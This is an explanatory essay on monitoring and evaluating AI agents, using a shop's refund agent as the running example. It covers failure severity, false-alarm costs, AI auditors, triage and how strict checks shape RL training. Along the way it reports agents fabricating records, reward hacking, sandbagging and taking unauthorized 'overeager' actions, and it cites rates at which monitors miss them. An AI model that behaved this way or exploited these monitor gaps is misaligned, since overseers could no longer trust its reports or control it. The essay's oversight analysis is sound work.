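A strict definition of a near miss would remove much of the disagreement. Anyone who records one should have to name both the harm and whatever prevented it. Suppose the agent tries to refund $640 for the kettle, the payment system blocks the request, and the agent then refunds $64. The run passes the check because the customer received the right amount, but it is still worth recording because only one safeguard prevented a large loss. Tuesday's apology would not count as a near miss, because nobody could name both a harm and something that prevented it.

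When the agent reaches a correct answer through invalid reasoning, the shop can pass the run and log a near miss. Pan and colleagues count such a run as a failure. Suppose the agent misreads the delivery date as five days ago instead of twelve and grants a refund that was due anyway. The run can pass because the customer got exactly what the policy promised. The misreading is still worth logging, because the same mistake on another request could lead to a refund the policy forbids.

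### A severity scale for the refund agent

The shop can log broadly and escalate narrowly if it gives each event a severity level:

| Level | Criterion | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One run breaks a requirement and the shop can fully correct it | A wrong refusal | Correct it and count it in the chart and the budget |
| 2 | Many customers share one problem, or a delay would make it worse | Forty customers get the wrong refund after a price update | Alert the person on duty the same day |
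| 3 | An event on the zero-tolerance list | Money sent to a stranger | Stop the action at once and investigate |

A near miss doesn't count toward the failure rate. It goes into a separate log with the level of harm it could have caused, and somebody reads that log every week. The blocked $640 refund would be a level 1 near miss if the shop could easily have recovered the money. If the refund had been going to a stranger's account, it would be level 3, and the shop might reasonably review it sooner.

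For every event at level 2 or 3, a person who knows the law should decide, separately from its severity, whether the shop must report it. The more severe events are often the reportable ones, but a contract with a payment provider may require the shop to report something it considers minor.

An agent's conduct can raise the severity level even if the damage is small. In the coding study, fabricating a record of work was enough to make a case severe. The refund agent would do the equivalent if it logged an identity check that it never made. The customer may have been genuine and the refund correct, but the check on the agent relies on that log, so the shop can no longer trust the other cases that check passed. Level 3 seems right until someone knows how often this has happened.

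The level should depend on the requirement and the harm, never on how surprised the reviewer was. For example, handing a case to a human may be rare and interrupt someone's work, but Pan and colleagues count it as a success when an agent lacks the information to decide and escalates instead of inventing an answer. Classing such handovers as incidents would penalize behavior the shop wants.

At level 3, the shop should save the full trajectory, the agent's instructions and the model version before anyone edits them. Developers naturally want to fix the instructions before investigating. Article 73 will require providers of high-risk systems to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The same caution makes sense for the refund agent, because if a developer changes the instructions, reruns the request and gets a correct refund,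 nobody can tell whether the change worked or the agent took a different path this time.

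## Weighing the cost of false alarms to reviewers

Every alert takes somebody's time, and when failures are rare, most of that time goes to runs with nothing wrong. Suppose a company operates refund agents for many shops. They complete 100,000 runs a day, of which 100 are real failures and the rest are acceptable. A monitor, meaning a check that watches live runs and alerts a person, catches 95 percent of the failures and flags 2 percent of the acceptable runs. The number of alerts per day is

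0.95 × 100 + 0.02 × 99,900 = 95 + 1,998 = 2,093

and only 4.5 percent of them are real. At five minutes each, they take about 174 hours to read, which is a full day's work for 22 people.

If the monitor flagged only 0.2 percent of acceptable runs, it would raise about 295 alerts, 32 percent of them real, and reviewers would need 25 hours to read them all. Better detection would help far less. A monitor that caught all 100 failures but still flagged 2 percent of acceptable runs would raise 2,098 alerts, fewer than 5 percent of them real.

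The argument comes from computer security, where *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied it to programs that search computer logs for break-ins. Its example is a small network that writes a million log records a day, 20 of which come from two break-ins. Even if a detector catches all 20, it can wrongly flag only about one in 100,000 harmless records for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, only about 2 percent of its alarms are real. The *base-rate fallacy* is the mistake of judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy without considering how rare the event is.

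A false positive rate of 2 percent is realistic for a good detector. *RH-Detect* (2026) tests how well models recognize reward hacking, in which an agent games its score instead of doing the task. Among the stronger detectors, a Gemini model wrongly flagged 2.2 percent of harmless runs and a Qwen model flagged 3.5 percent. The weakest, GPT-5 Nano, flagged 35.3 percent, which would produce about 35,000 false alerts a day for a company with 100,000 harmless runs a day.

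A larger share of alerts are real when failures are more common. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found a 1.9 percent rate of severe evasion in the public coding sessions described earlier. At that rate, 48 percent of the same monitor's alerts would be real.

### Alarm fatigue

People who get many useless alarms tend to respond to them more slowly or not at all. Hospitals call this *alarm fatigue*. Staff may get so used to the sound that they stop noticing it, or they may stop trusting the alarm. Psychologists have also described *probability matching*, in which people respond to about the same share of alarms as they believe to be real. A reviewer who did this with the company's 2,093 alerts, choosing at random, would open 4.5 percent of them and find about four of the 95 real failures.

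Axelsson feared that operators would learn to ignore all alarms even when they had time to investigate every one. Nobody had tested this for intrusion detection systems, so he relied on research from power stations, paper mills and similar plants. He took it to indicate that most operators lose faith in a device well before half its alarms are false. He also repeated old advice that burglars should enter a building while it is in normal use, because guards who hear false alarms all day are less likely to react to a real one.

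Hospitals provide the most data. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 intensive care patients for 31 days. Most of the more than 2.5 million alarms were silent messages on a screen, but the audible ones still came to 187 per bed per day. Four nurse scientists examined 12,671 arrhythmia alarms and judged 88.8 percent of them false. The paper also describes a patient who died in 2010 after a cardiac arrest. No one on the unit remembered hearing the repeated low-heart-rate alarms that preceded it.

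These figures measure how many useless alarms nurses get, but not how the alarms affect them. Paine, Goel and colleagues, in *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions*, found only two studies that compared nurses' alarm load with their response times. In one, nurses took 57.6 seconds to respond to the quarter of patients with the most alarms and 45.4 seconds for the quarter with the fewest, but they were no slower after more *false* alarms. In the other, response times rose steadily with the number of alarms in the previous two hours that had needed no action. The results may conflict partly because the studies counted different alarms, since an accurate alarm can still need no action. Both studies were also observational, and nurses whose patients set off many alarms may respond more slowly because they are busier.

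A later study filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 children over 551 hours. According to *Study* in Becker's Hospital Review, 50 of the 11,745 alarms required action, and the adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes. That delay is dangerous if one of the 50 is a cardiac arrest, but the nurses weren't necessarily careless. When only one alarm in 235 requires action, a nurse who always responded immediately would neglect other patients.

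Training seems to help only a little. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, nurses silenced, delayed, ignored or switched off 61 percent of alarms without investigating the cause. After they received a manual on handling alarms, the figure fell to 53 percent.

### Approval prompts and AI auditors

Coding agents have their own version of this problem, often called *approval fatigue*. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked the user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93 percent of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 percent. Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts. But 62 percent of users had at some point bypassed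 the prompts or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands.

Anthropic also ran an experiment in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. In automatic mode, where another model decides whether an action may go ahead, the system blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 percent).

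Fatigue during the session can explain only part of this, because about 83 percent of testers approved the command early on. They may have brought the habit with them, or cared less because the code wasn't theirs. The experiment also doesn't show how much better people would do if more prompts deserved a refusal. Still, users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they evidently read some requests carefully, though they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because they see a danger.

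Models that audit agents' records after a run also raise false alarms. METR (2025) published MALT, a dataset of 10,919 agent transcripts, some of which contain reward hacking or *sandbagging* (deliberate underperformance). The best monitors caught 80 to 90 percent of the bad runs when the threshold was set so that they wrongly flagged 5 percent of harmless ones. METR considered this useful for teams with time to check some false positives, but saw much room for improvement for teams that can accept very few.

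In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated the test a year later with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Opus 4.8. At the same 5 percent, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80 percent of the sandbagging. But the harder Hall and Thompson tried to catch every case, the more false alarms they had to review. They concluded that the models they tested were extremely useful for estimating how common bad behavior is, but not a feasible way to catch nearly every instance.

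At the company, a 5 percent false flag rate on 99,900 acceptable runs produces 4,995 false alerts a day, or 416 hours of reading. Someone who has to find each failure must read every alert, though reading a sample and correcting for the auditor's known errors is enough to estimate the failure rate. The task may also be harder than METR's transcripts suggest, because researchers had instructed many of the agents to misbehave, and METR warns that these cases are often obvious.

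### Wrong rules and inaccurate detectors

A useless alert takes a reviewer the same five minutes whatever caused it, but the remedy depends on the cause. Sometimes the rule defines failure wrongly, so the monitor correctly detects behavior that no requirement forbids. For example, if the rule is to alert someone whenever the agent changes the order of its steps, Tuesday's kettle refund triggers it every time. In other cases the rule describes a real failure, but the detector wrongly finds one that never happened. For example, a model might flag a payment as going to a stranger because the customer had recently changed her surname.

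Most studies of alarm fatigue don't separate these causes. Paine and colleagues counted false alarms together with accurate but unnecessary ones because the original studies measured accuracy so differently. The alarms that Drew and colleagues examined show both problems. The 88.8 percent that were false are detector errors, and Drew and colleagues note that even brushing one's teeth can set off an alarm. But of the 168 accurate alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm, 93 percent were for episodes too short to treat. The monitor's definition required only six abnormal beats in a row at 100 or more per minute, which takes less than four seconds, so even a perfect detector would have sounded an alarm for these short episodes.

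The mix of false, irrelevant and useful alarms varies greatly between hospitals. *Robust parameter extraction for decision support using multimodal intensive care data* cites a study of 2,942 alarms in which 86 percent were false, 6 percent were accurate but clinically irrelevant, and 8 percent mattered. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites another study in which 70.8 percent of alarms were valid and only 15.3 percent were false. Better sensors would remove most of the useless alarms in the first case, but not in the second.

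The company can find its own mix by checking 100 random false alerts to see whether the event in the rule really happened. If it did in 75 of them, about 1,500 of the 1,998 daily false alerts come from a rule that no requirement supports. Deleting that rule would leave about 595 alerts a day, 16 percent of them real, without losing any real failures. Making the detector less sensitive nearly always loses some.

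A rule that raises many useless alerts may still enforce a real requirement. Hospital monitors commonly sound an alarm when a patient's blood oxygen falls below 90 percent. In a randomized trial described by Paine and colleagues, lowering the limit to 85 percent reduced alarms by 61 percent, but patients had significantly more episodes of genuinely low oxygen.

### When an alert is worth reading

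As *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* puts the dilemma for break-ins, acting on every signal is costly, and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. The costs of the two possible mistakes show where to draw the line. Let p be the probability that a run is a failure, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Flagging the run has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of pM. Flagging is cheaper when

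p > F / (F + M)

When a person reads an alert, F is the cost of the reader's time, which is $5 for five minutes at $60 an hour. M is what the company saves by catching a failure, minus the cost of reading the alert.

Suppose the agent forgets to tell a customer when the refund will arrive, and the customer writes again, which costs the company $20. Then M is $15, and the company should flag a run only if the probability of this failure is above 5/20, or 25 percent. If the agent might instead publish the customer database, at a cost of $2 million, the threshold falls to 5/2,000,000, or one in 400,000. The average alert in the opening example has a 4.5 percent chance of being real, so it is worth reading if an uncaught failure costs more than about $110.

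The rule requires the probability that a run failed. A detector's score of 80 out of 100 means an 80 percent chance of failure only if about 80 percent of past runs with that score were failures. The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the alert does. In Claude Code's automatic mode, a false alarm blocks one command, and the agent usually finds another way. A false alarm that holds back a refund makes a customer wait.

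The rule also assumes that somebody has time to read every alert above the threshold. Suppose the company has three reviewers, who can read 288 alerts in an eight-hour day, and its 2,093 alerts fall into three groups:

| Suspected failure | Alerts a day | Real failures | Cost of each if nobody catches it | Average saving per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's data shown to a stranger | 100 | 2 | $10,000 | $200.00 |
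| Refund missing or too small | 250 | 50 | $64 | $12.80 |
| No date in the message | 1,743 | 43 | $20 | $0.49 |

Reading an alert costs $5, so the data and refund alerts are worth reading but the date alerts are not. Reading all 350 worthwhile alerts would take 29 hours, and the reviewers have only 24. They should read all 100 data alerts and 188 of the refund alerts. Reading any other alert would then mean skipping a refund alert worth $12.80, so it would have to save at least that much on average, instead of $5. This raises the minimum probability that an alert must be real to justify reading it from 25 to 64 percent for a missing date, and from one in 400,000 to about one in 156,000 for a published database.

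If the alerts were sorted by probability alone, reviewers would never reach the data alerts, which are real 2 percent of the time but account for most of the money at risk. They would instead read all 250 refund alerts, which are real 20 percent of the time, and then 38 date alerts, which are real 2.5 percent of the time.

The formula leaves out the cost of fatigue. Each useless alert can make reviewers worse at reading the others. Suppose the company hires enough people to read every alert, and they would recognize 90 percent of the real failures if they read only the data and refund alerts. Catching every missing date would save at most $860 a day. If the 1,743 extra alerts lowered the reviewers' success rate from 90 percent to below about 87 percent, the company would lose money by adding them, even if reading them cost nothing.

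### Whether rare disasters justify many false alarms

Someone responsible for a dangerous system could object that a false alarm wastes five minutes, while a miss can ruin the company. The formula supports this objection, because a threshold of one in 400,000 means the company should accept hundreds of thousands of false alarms to catch one published database.

But if reviewers catch only a share h of the real failures they are shown, the average saving per alert is multiplied by h. At 13.6 percent, the rate among Anthropic's testers, a refund alert saves $1.74 on average and is no longer worth $5 of a reviewer's time. A data alert still saves about $27, so it remains worth reading, but reviewers would miss about six out of seven real leaks.

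Reviewers can also get more alerts than they can read. If one run in a million publishes the database, a run needs to look only 2.5 times as risky as average to cross the threshold. A tenth of all runs could easily do so, producing 10,000 alerts a day that would take 833 hours to read. For disasters like this, it is better to restrict the agent's permissions and save human approval for the few actions that need it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which is compatible with its testers' poor results if such requests are rare enough for people to read properly.

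### What AI triage misses

Teams short of reviewers usually have a model read the alerts first. This *triage* removes most false alarms, but it also discards some real ones. Anthropic has published figures for both effects in Claude Code's automatic mode. A fast filter examines each risky action and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, the model reviews the same evidence again, reasoning step by step.

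| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter followed by reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

*Overeager* actions are dangerous actions that the agent took to help the user without the user's authorization. The 17 percent miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so its 95 percent interval runs from about 9 to 30 percent, but misses also roughly tripled on the much larger synthetic set.

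At these rates, the fast filter would raise 8,585 alerts over the company's 100,000 runs, which would take 715 hours to read. Triage would reduce this to 483 alerts and 40 hours. It would remove about 8,090 false alarms a day but miss about 10 more of the 100 real failures. If each false alarm costs $5, triage is worthwhile when a missed failure costs less than about $3,900. It would therefore make sense for the refund alerts but not for the data alerts, which the company should send straight to a person.

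In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had authorized. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" has not authorized the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic had not found a change to the instructions that fixed this without doing more harm than good. An outside test suggests that vague requests make the problem much worse. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, researchers from HKUST and ETH Zurich varied how precisely users specified jobs such as deleting old branches. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked (81 percent) and blocked 22 of 111 that were fine. A Claude model labeled the actions and humans verified the labels. Anthropic has since strengthened the system, so current figures may be better.

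A model that reads alerts can also repeat an earlier false alarm. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), a model audited work by chains of agents, some of which had raised false alarms. The auditor had been told that there might be no defect and that reporting none could be correct. In one set of chains, it blamed an agent in 62.6 percent of the defect-free cases that followed a false alarm, but in only 40.4 percent of the cases with a real defect. It almost never raised a concern that no earlier agent had raised.

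Missing evidence can be part of the problem. *BenchShield* (2026) gave a model the task, the agent's trajectory and the recorded result for 40 runs, but no records from the computer that hosted them. The model missed 65 percent of the reward hacking and flagged 62.5 percent of the legitimate runs, which is worse than random guessing.

A rule for flagging runs that works well on one set of tasks may not work well on another. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) flags a run if a model labels any action malicious or three actions suspicious. On one set of runs, counting suspicious actions added eight correct detections and one false alarm. On another, it added two correct detections and five false alarms.

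Triage can also be expensive. When METR investigated how OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face's systems, it had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Hall and Thompson report that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis and still warned that its analysis agents might have made errors nobody had caught. One of the analysis models often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing.

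Having a person review the model's judgments doesn't fully solve the problem of false positives. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 people searched for flaws in generative AI with and without the help of AI agents. They found significantly more successful attacks with the agents, but often accepted the detector's assessments with little change.

Triage can also sort alerts without discarding any. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) ranks alerts for human review and leaves the monitor's original decisions in force until a person has checked them. If reviewers never reach the bottom of the list, the alerts there are discarded in practice.

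Whichever method the company chooses, it should have people read a random sample of the alerts that triage sets aside. In the example above, triage sets aside about 8,100 alerts a day, of which about 10 are real failures, so a sample of 100 would contain none of them 88 percent of the time. Reading 100 a day for a month would take 250 hours and turn up about four real failures.

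## How wrongly recorded failures change the agent

A reviewer can close a false alarm in five minutes, but any change made because of it stays in the agent. Suppose the shop had believed the exact-match test when it failed Tuesday's refund. A developer might have told the agent always to look up the order before reading the policy, or replaced its free-form messages with a fixed template. The first change would stop the agent from telling a customer who had lost the order number whether a cracked kettle qualifies for a refund, and the second would stop it from explaining that the money was going to a new card.

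The developer might also lower the sampling temperature to make runs more alike. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, this made one agent less successful but no more consistent. Training the model on the verdicts is the hardest change to undo.

### Correcting a process after every miss

Editing the agent after each failure can do harm even when the failures are real. The statistician W. Edwards Deming demonstrated this with an experiment in which someone drops marbles through a funnel onto a sheet of paper with a target, and each marble comes to rest a random distance from the target. According to the Deming Institute, the experiment shows the harm of changing a process without first studying why it varies, which Deming called *tampering*.

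Quality America's *tampering effects and diagnosis* lists Deming's four rules for aiming the funnel. The first is to leave it alone. The second is to move it after each drop by the size of the last miss, in the opposite direction. Let e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on be the random errors of the drops, each with variance σ². The first marble lands at e₁, so the funnel moves to −e₁ and the second marble lands at e₂ − e₁. The funnel then moves to −e₂, and the third marble lands at e₃ − e₂. Every later marble carries two random errors instead of one, so the variance is

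σ² + σ² = 2σ²

and the typical miss is 41 percent larger than if nobody had touched the funnel. The fourth rule places the funnel wherever the last marble stopped. The errors then add up, and after n drops the variance is nσ².

The Deming Institute's *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation (Experiment)* describes a similar experiment with a catapult. Volunteers who adjusted their aim as they saw fit got the most varied results. Keeping the catapult still and launching it the same way every time reduced the variation significantly.

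The factor of two doesn't carry over to editing prompts, because it requires each correction to equal the last miss, and a failed run doesn't measure the size of the miss. The funnel also starts out aimed at the target, while a prompt may be wrong from the start. If the agent's instructions wrongly say that customers have 14 days to ask for a refund, one failed run is enough to justify correcting them.

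The danger of reacting to single results does apply to agents. Suppose the agent succeeds 95 percent of the time, and after a failure a developer edits the instructions and reruns the request. The rerun passes 95 percent of the time if the edit did nothing, and 85 percent of the time if the edit lowered the success rate to 85 percent, so the developer will keep most edits that do this much harm. If each edit is as likely to raise the rate by one percentage point as to lower it by one, 16 edits will typically move it about four points up or down, which resembles the fourth rule more than the second.

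False failures lead developers to try to fix problems that don't exist. In the shop's audit, 44 percent of recorded failures were false, so a developer who edited the agent after every recorded failure would be responding to a good run almost half the time. The developer should read the run and identify the requirement it broke before editing the agent, then test the edit on the full release gate as well as on the request that failed.

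### Eight answers and a strict check

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training makes the attempts that earned a high reward more likely. The reward is often just the check's verdict, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A common method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to the same task and scores each one against the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the rewards) / standard deviation of the rewards

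Training makes answers with a positive score more likely and answers with a negative score less likely.

Suppose the model gives eight answers and four are correct, but the check fails two of the correct ones because it doesn't recognize their form. These two errors lower the mean reward from 0.5 to 0.25 and the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.433.

| Answers | Score with a correct check | Score with the strict check |
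|---|---|---|
| Two correct, expected form | +1 | +1.73 |
| Two correct, unexpected form | +1 | −0.58 |
| Four wrong | −1 | −0.58 |

With the strict check, training discourages two correct answers as strongly as the four wrong ones. It also reinforces the expected form more, and discourages wrong answers less, than it would with an accurate check. If the unrecognized answers are refunds like Tuesday's, the model learns to avoid apologizing, or to avoid reading the policy first.

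If all four correct answers had the unexpected form, every reward would be zero. Every score would then be zero too, and the model would learn nothing from the task.

Combining several signals in the reward can soften the effect of wrongly recorded failures. *EnvFactory* (2026), which trains agents to use tools, notes that independent lookups can come in any order. Its reward combines a match with the reference calls, a comparison of the final database states and a penalty for long runs. An agent that takes a different route can still earn part of the reward, though it may score lower than an equally good run that resembles the reference.

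### How often training rewards reject correct work

Much of the evidence comes from mathematics, where a program compares the model's final answer with a stored one. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used two language models to regrade 226,000 answers that a widely used checker had marked wrong. Both models judged 87,000 of them (38.5 percent) correct, and a manual review of 200 of these found only one that had been misjudged. The percentage is a share of the answers marked wrong, although the paper's abstract applies it to all of the model's answers. The most common causes of the false failures were words in the answer, formatting, and notation, such as an interval written as an inequality.

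During training, the checker wrongly rejected about 20 percent of sampled answers on average. In the early stages, it marked no answer correct for half of the questions, while the language models marked none correct for only 35 percent. The checker therefore rejected every correct answer on about 15 percent of questions.

Xu and colleagues then trained a small model, TinyV, to reconsider each rejection. Using it in training raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 51.8 to 54.5 percent for one model and from 57.2 to 60.0 percent for another, with about 6 percent training overhead. The training questions were ones on which the checker had rejected correct answers, which favors TinyV. Nearly all of the first model's gain came from one benchmark, which the researchers had built from questions with hard-to-verify answers. However, a rule-based checker graded the other three benchmarks,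 so better answers in forms it rejects could not have raised those scores.

How much correct work a checker rejects can depend on trivial details. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote correct answers without changing their mathematical meaning and gave them to four checkers. The strictest accepted 53.8 percent and the most lenient 95.2 percent. Whitespace and punctuation, such as a period at the end, caused 93 percent of one checker's rejections. Models don't produce all these rewrites equally often, so acceptance rates during training will differ from these.

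The most direct evidence for agents comes from *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which audited SWE-Gym, a collection of real programming tasks for training agents. Two models examined every condition in the tests, and the audit counted a test as too strict only if it rejected an actual alternative fix that followed the task description. Of 2,001 tasks, 1,091 (55 percent) had such a test. One test relied on a private function that the description never mentioned. In another task, adding one sentence to the description raised a model's successes from zero to seven out of eight attempts.

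Zhang and colleagues then trained a model with 9 billion parameters on 512 original tasks, and separately on 512 audited tasks of similar difficulty. Averaged over three training runs, the model scored 2.4 percentage points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro after training on the audited tasks than after training on the original ones.

Developers often use a filter that takes less effort and drops every task the model never solves. In the original set, 74 percent of these tasks had a test that was too strict, compared with 20 percent of the tasks the model sometimes solved. Yet dropping them brought no comparable gain. As the eight-answer example shows, when the check rejects every answer, all the scores are zero, so the task wastes computing time but teaches the model nothing false. The filter leaves in the harmful tasks, where some correct answers pass and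 others fail. These supplied about a fifth of the groups from which the model learned anything.

### Whether training recovers from a strict check

A gain of two or three points may look small when roughly a quarter of the 512 original training tasks had tests that were too strict. (The share was lower than in the whole collection because the researchers limited the number of tasks that the model never solved.) One reason may be that training tolerates many errors if they are random. Let f be the false failure rate and m the share of wrong answers that the check passes. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, find that learning then depends on

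J = 1 − f − m

which is also the denominator in the correction for an imperfect judge. As long as J is positive, errors mainly slow learning. At zero the model learns nothing, and below zero it learns to give wrong answers.

Experiments with random errors have mostly found small effects on training. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, randomly reversed the verdicts on whole groups of programs. At error rates of up to 20 percent, the trained model scored on average within one point of a normally trained model, though at 20 percent the confidence interval ran from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), randomly rejecting 10 percent of correct mathematical answers lowered single-attempt accuracy from 48.4 to 47.8 percent.

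But a strict check rejects the same form every time, so its errors aren't random. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by rejecting correct arithmetic answers that contained a common formatting mark. The models stopped using the mark, then caught up with normally trained models. In a more extreme test, the check rejected every answer in English. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, while an Olmo model learned to insert repetitive English words that got past the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic.

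Accuracy recovered in these experiments, but the rejected habit did not return. If the shop trained its agent with the exact-match test, the agent might end up handling refunds as well as before but never apologizing. The test would then record few false failures, because the agent would no longer produce the runs that the test wrongly rejects. An audit after training could show that the test is accurate without revealing that it had shaped the agent, so the time to audit is before training and early in it.

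Recovery also requires that the check accept another form of correct answer that the agent can find. If the check rejects every correct answer about gift cards, for example, training can't teach the agent to handle gift cards.

Wrongly accepted answers can do much more damage than wrongly rejected ones. When Egashira and colleagues rewarded any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write imitation code with made-up results, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the type of error matters more than its frequency, and that the worst results occur when a model can learn to trigger a wrong pass. It also found that rules for matching answers mostly err by rejecting correct work, while language models acting as judges mostly err by accepting wrong work. A team that replaces a strict rule with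 a lenient judge may therefore avoid slow learning but end up with an agent that cheats.

The coding results are less alarming. In the SWE-Gym audit, about a quarter of the fixes that passed were wrong, but adding tests that caught a quarter of the wrong fixes made no detectable difference to the trained model. A model can exploit a wrong pass only if it can find and repeat its cause.

### When variation is worth keeping

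Variation between runs is useful when someone can choose among several attempts. A programmer who gets five fixes from a coding agent gains nothing from the last four if all five follow the same plan to the same result.

Training needs variation, because eight identical answers earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. Variation also helps an agent get past obstacles. If the order lookup is down, an agent that has learned only one sequence of steps may be stuck, while one that sometimes starts with a different step may find the order through the customer's email address. Training for this would usually include runs in which something went wrong and the agent recovered, but *CLEANER* (2026) replaces failed tool calls in the training record with the agent's later corrections, so that the model learns the right step instead of a habit of failing and repairing. That is sensible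 if the agent caused the error, but an agent can't avoid an outage by reasoning better, so it still needs practice at recovering from one.

Creative work also needs variety, for example when someone asks for ten slogans for a kettle. These reasons for variety don't apply to the refund amount, where variation can only do harm.

### Why trained models give less varied answers

Models usually give less varied answers after *post-training*, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Some of this loss is desirable. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) separates three changes that can look alike: the model gives fewer wrong answers, it words the same solution more uniformly, or it stops using some valid solutions. Only the last counts as a collapse among correct solutions. The paper measures this collapse with an effective number of solutions, exp(H), where H is the entropy of the distribution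 over distinct valid solutions. An agent that uses four valid routes equally often has an effective number of 4. If it uses one route 97 percent of the time and each of the other three 1 percent of the time, the number falls to about 1.2.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) traced the loss through the published stages of Olmo 3, a family of open models. They sampled 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning. The table shows each stage's change as a percentage of the original model's diversity.

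| Version | Imitating examples | Learning from preferred answers | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss came from the first two stages, which don't train on pass/fail rewards. Think's largest loss came when it imitated reasoning from only two other models. Bad failure definitions can't explain these losses, unless somebody used a faulty check to select the examples.

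Reinforcement learning accounts for a net loss of 5 to 7 points in two versions and a small gain in the third. Even if false failures caused all of the loss at that stage, they would explain only a small part of the total for Instruct. Their real share is probably smaller, because training can narrow the output even when the check is perfect. Common correct answers appear in more samples, so training strengthens them more often. Some effects were much larger than the averages. On a set of school mathematics problems, reinforcement learning removed 37 percent of Instruct's original diversity. The effect also varied with the type of reward, as RL-Zero models kept 99 percent of their diversity when rewarded for following format instructions but 88 percent when rewarded for passing code tests.

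These figures come from models with 7 billion parameters and don't separate the effects of correct and incorrect verdicts. They suggest that better failure criteria would restore only a little of the lost variety. But false failures can determine which valid answers disappear, as the formatting experiment showed. The shop can also fix its own check more easily than it can change how a supplier trained the model.

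How much lost diversity matters depends on the task. On the school mathematics problems, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the original Olmo model's accuracy by 24 points, from 56 to about 80 percent. Think gained only 0.4 points this way, but its first answer was already right 93 percent of the time. On a set of programming problems, Think beat Instruct on one attempt, 87.7 to 81.2 percent, but Instruct did better when only one of 16 attempts had to succeed, 98.2 to 95.7 percent. In creative writing, the effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, yet a model acting as judge chose the trained models' stories more than 97 percent of the time.

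Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning reduces the range of problems a model can solve at all, and *CoScale-RL* (2026) describes both sides. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that it narrows this range, while the developers of the ProRL method claimed that longer training can widen it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gave models 256 attempts per problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised success in some settings and lowered it in others, leaving the average slightly below that of the original models. A method that took account of what the model could already solve raised the average.

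Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) found in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* that reinforcement learning slightly widened the range of questions an agent could solve. They gave a search agent 64 attempts at each of 100 questions that required one search to build on another. The original model solved 77, the model trained by reinforcement learning solved 81, and a model trained to imitate expert runs solved 73. The reward required a nearly exact match with a stored answer, so a strict answer check doesn't necessarily narrow what an agent can do if the agent is free to choose how it reaches the answer. However, the net gain was only four questions, and the agent showed no change on mathematics, which its training didn't cover.

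Part of the disagreement may come from the pass@k measure. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) points out that pass@k counts only whether an answer is correct, so it can't detect when a model that used to solve a problem in four ways now solves it in one. A team that wants its model to keep several valid approaches has to count them before and after training.

### The case for repeatable behavior

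Someone who has to answer for the agent may reasonably want less variation. A regulator investigating a complaint might want to replay a case and see the same decision, and a customer who uses the agent every week might rely on it to work the same way each time. Repeatable behavior also makes it easier to tell whether an edit changed the agent's behavior.

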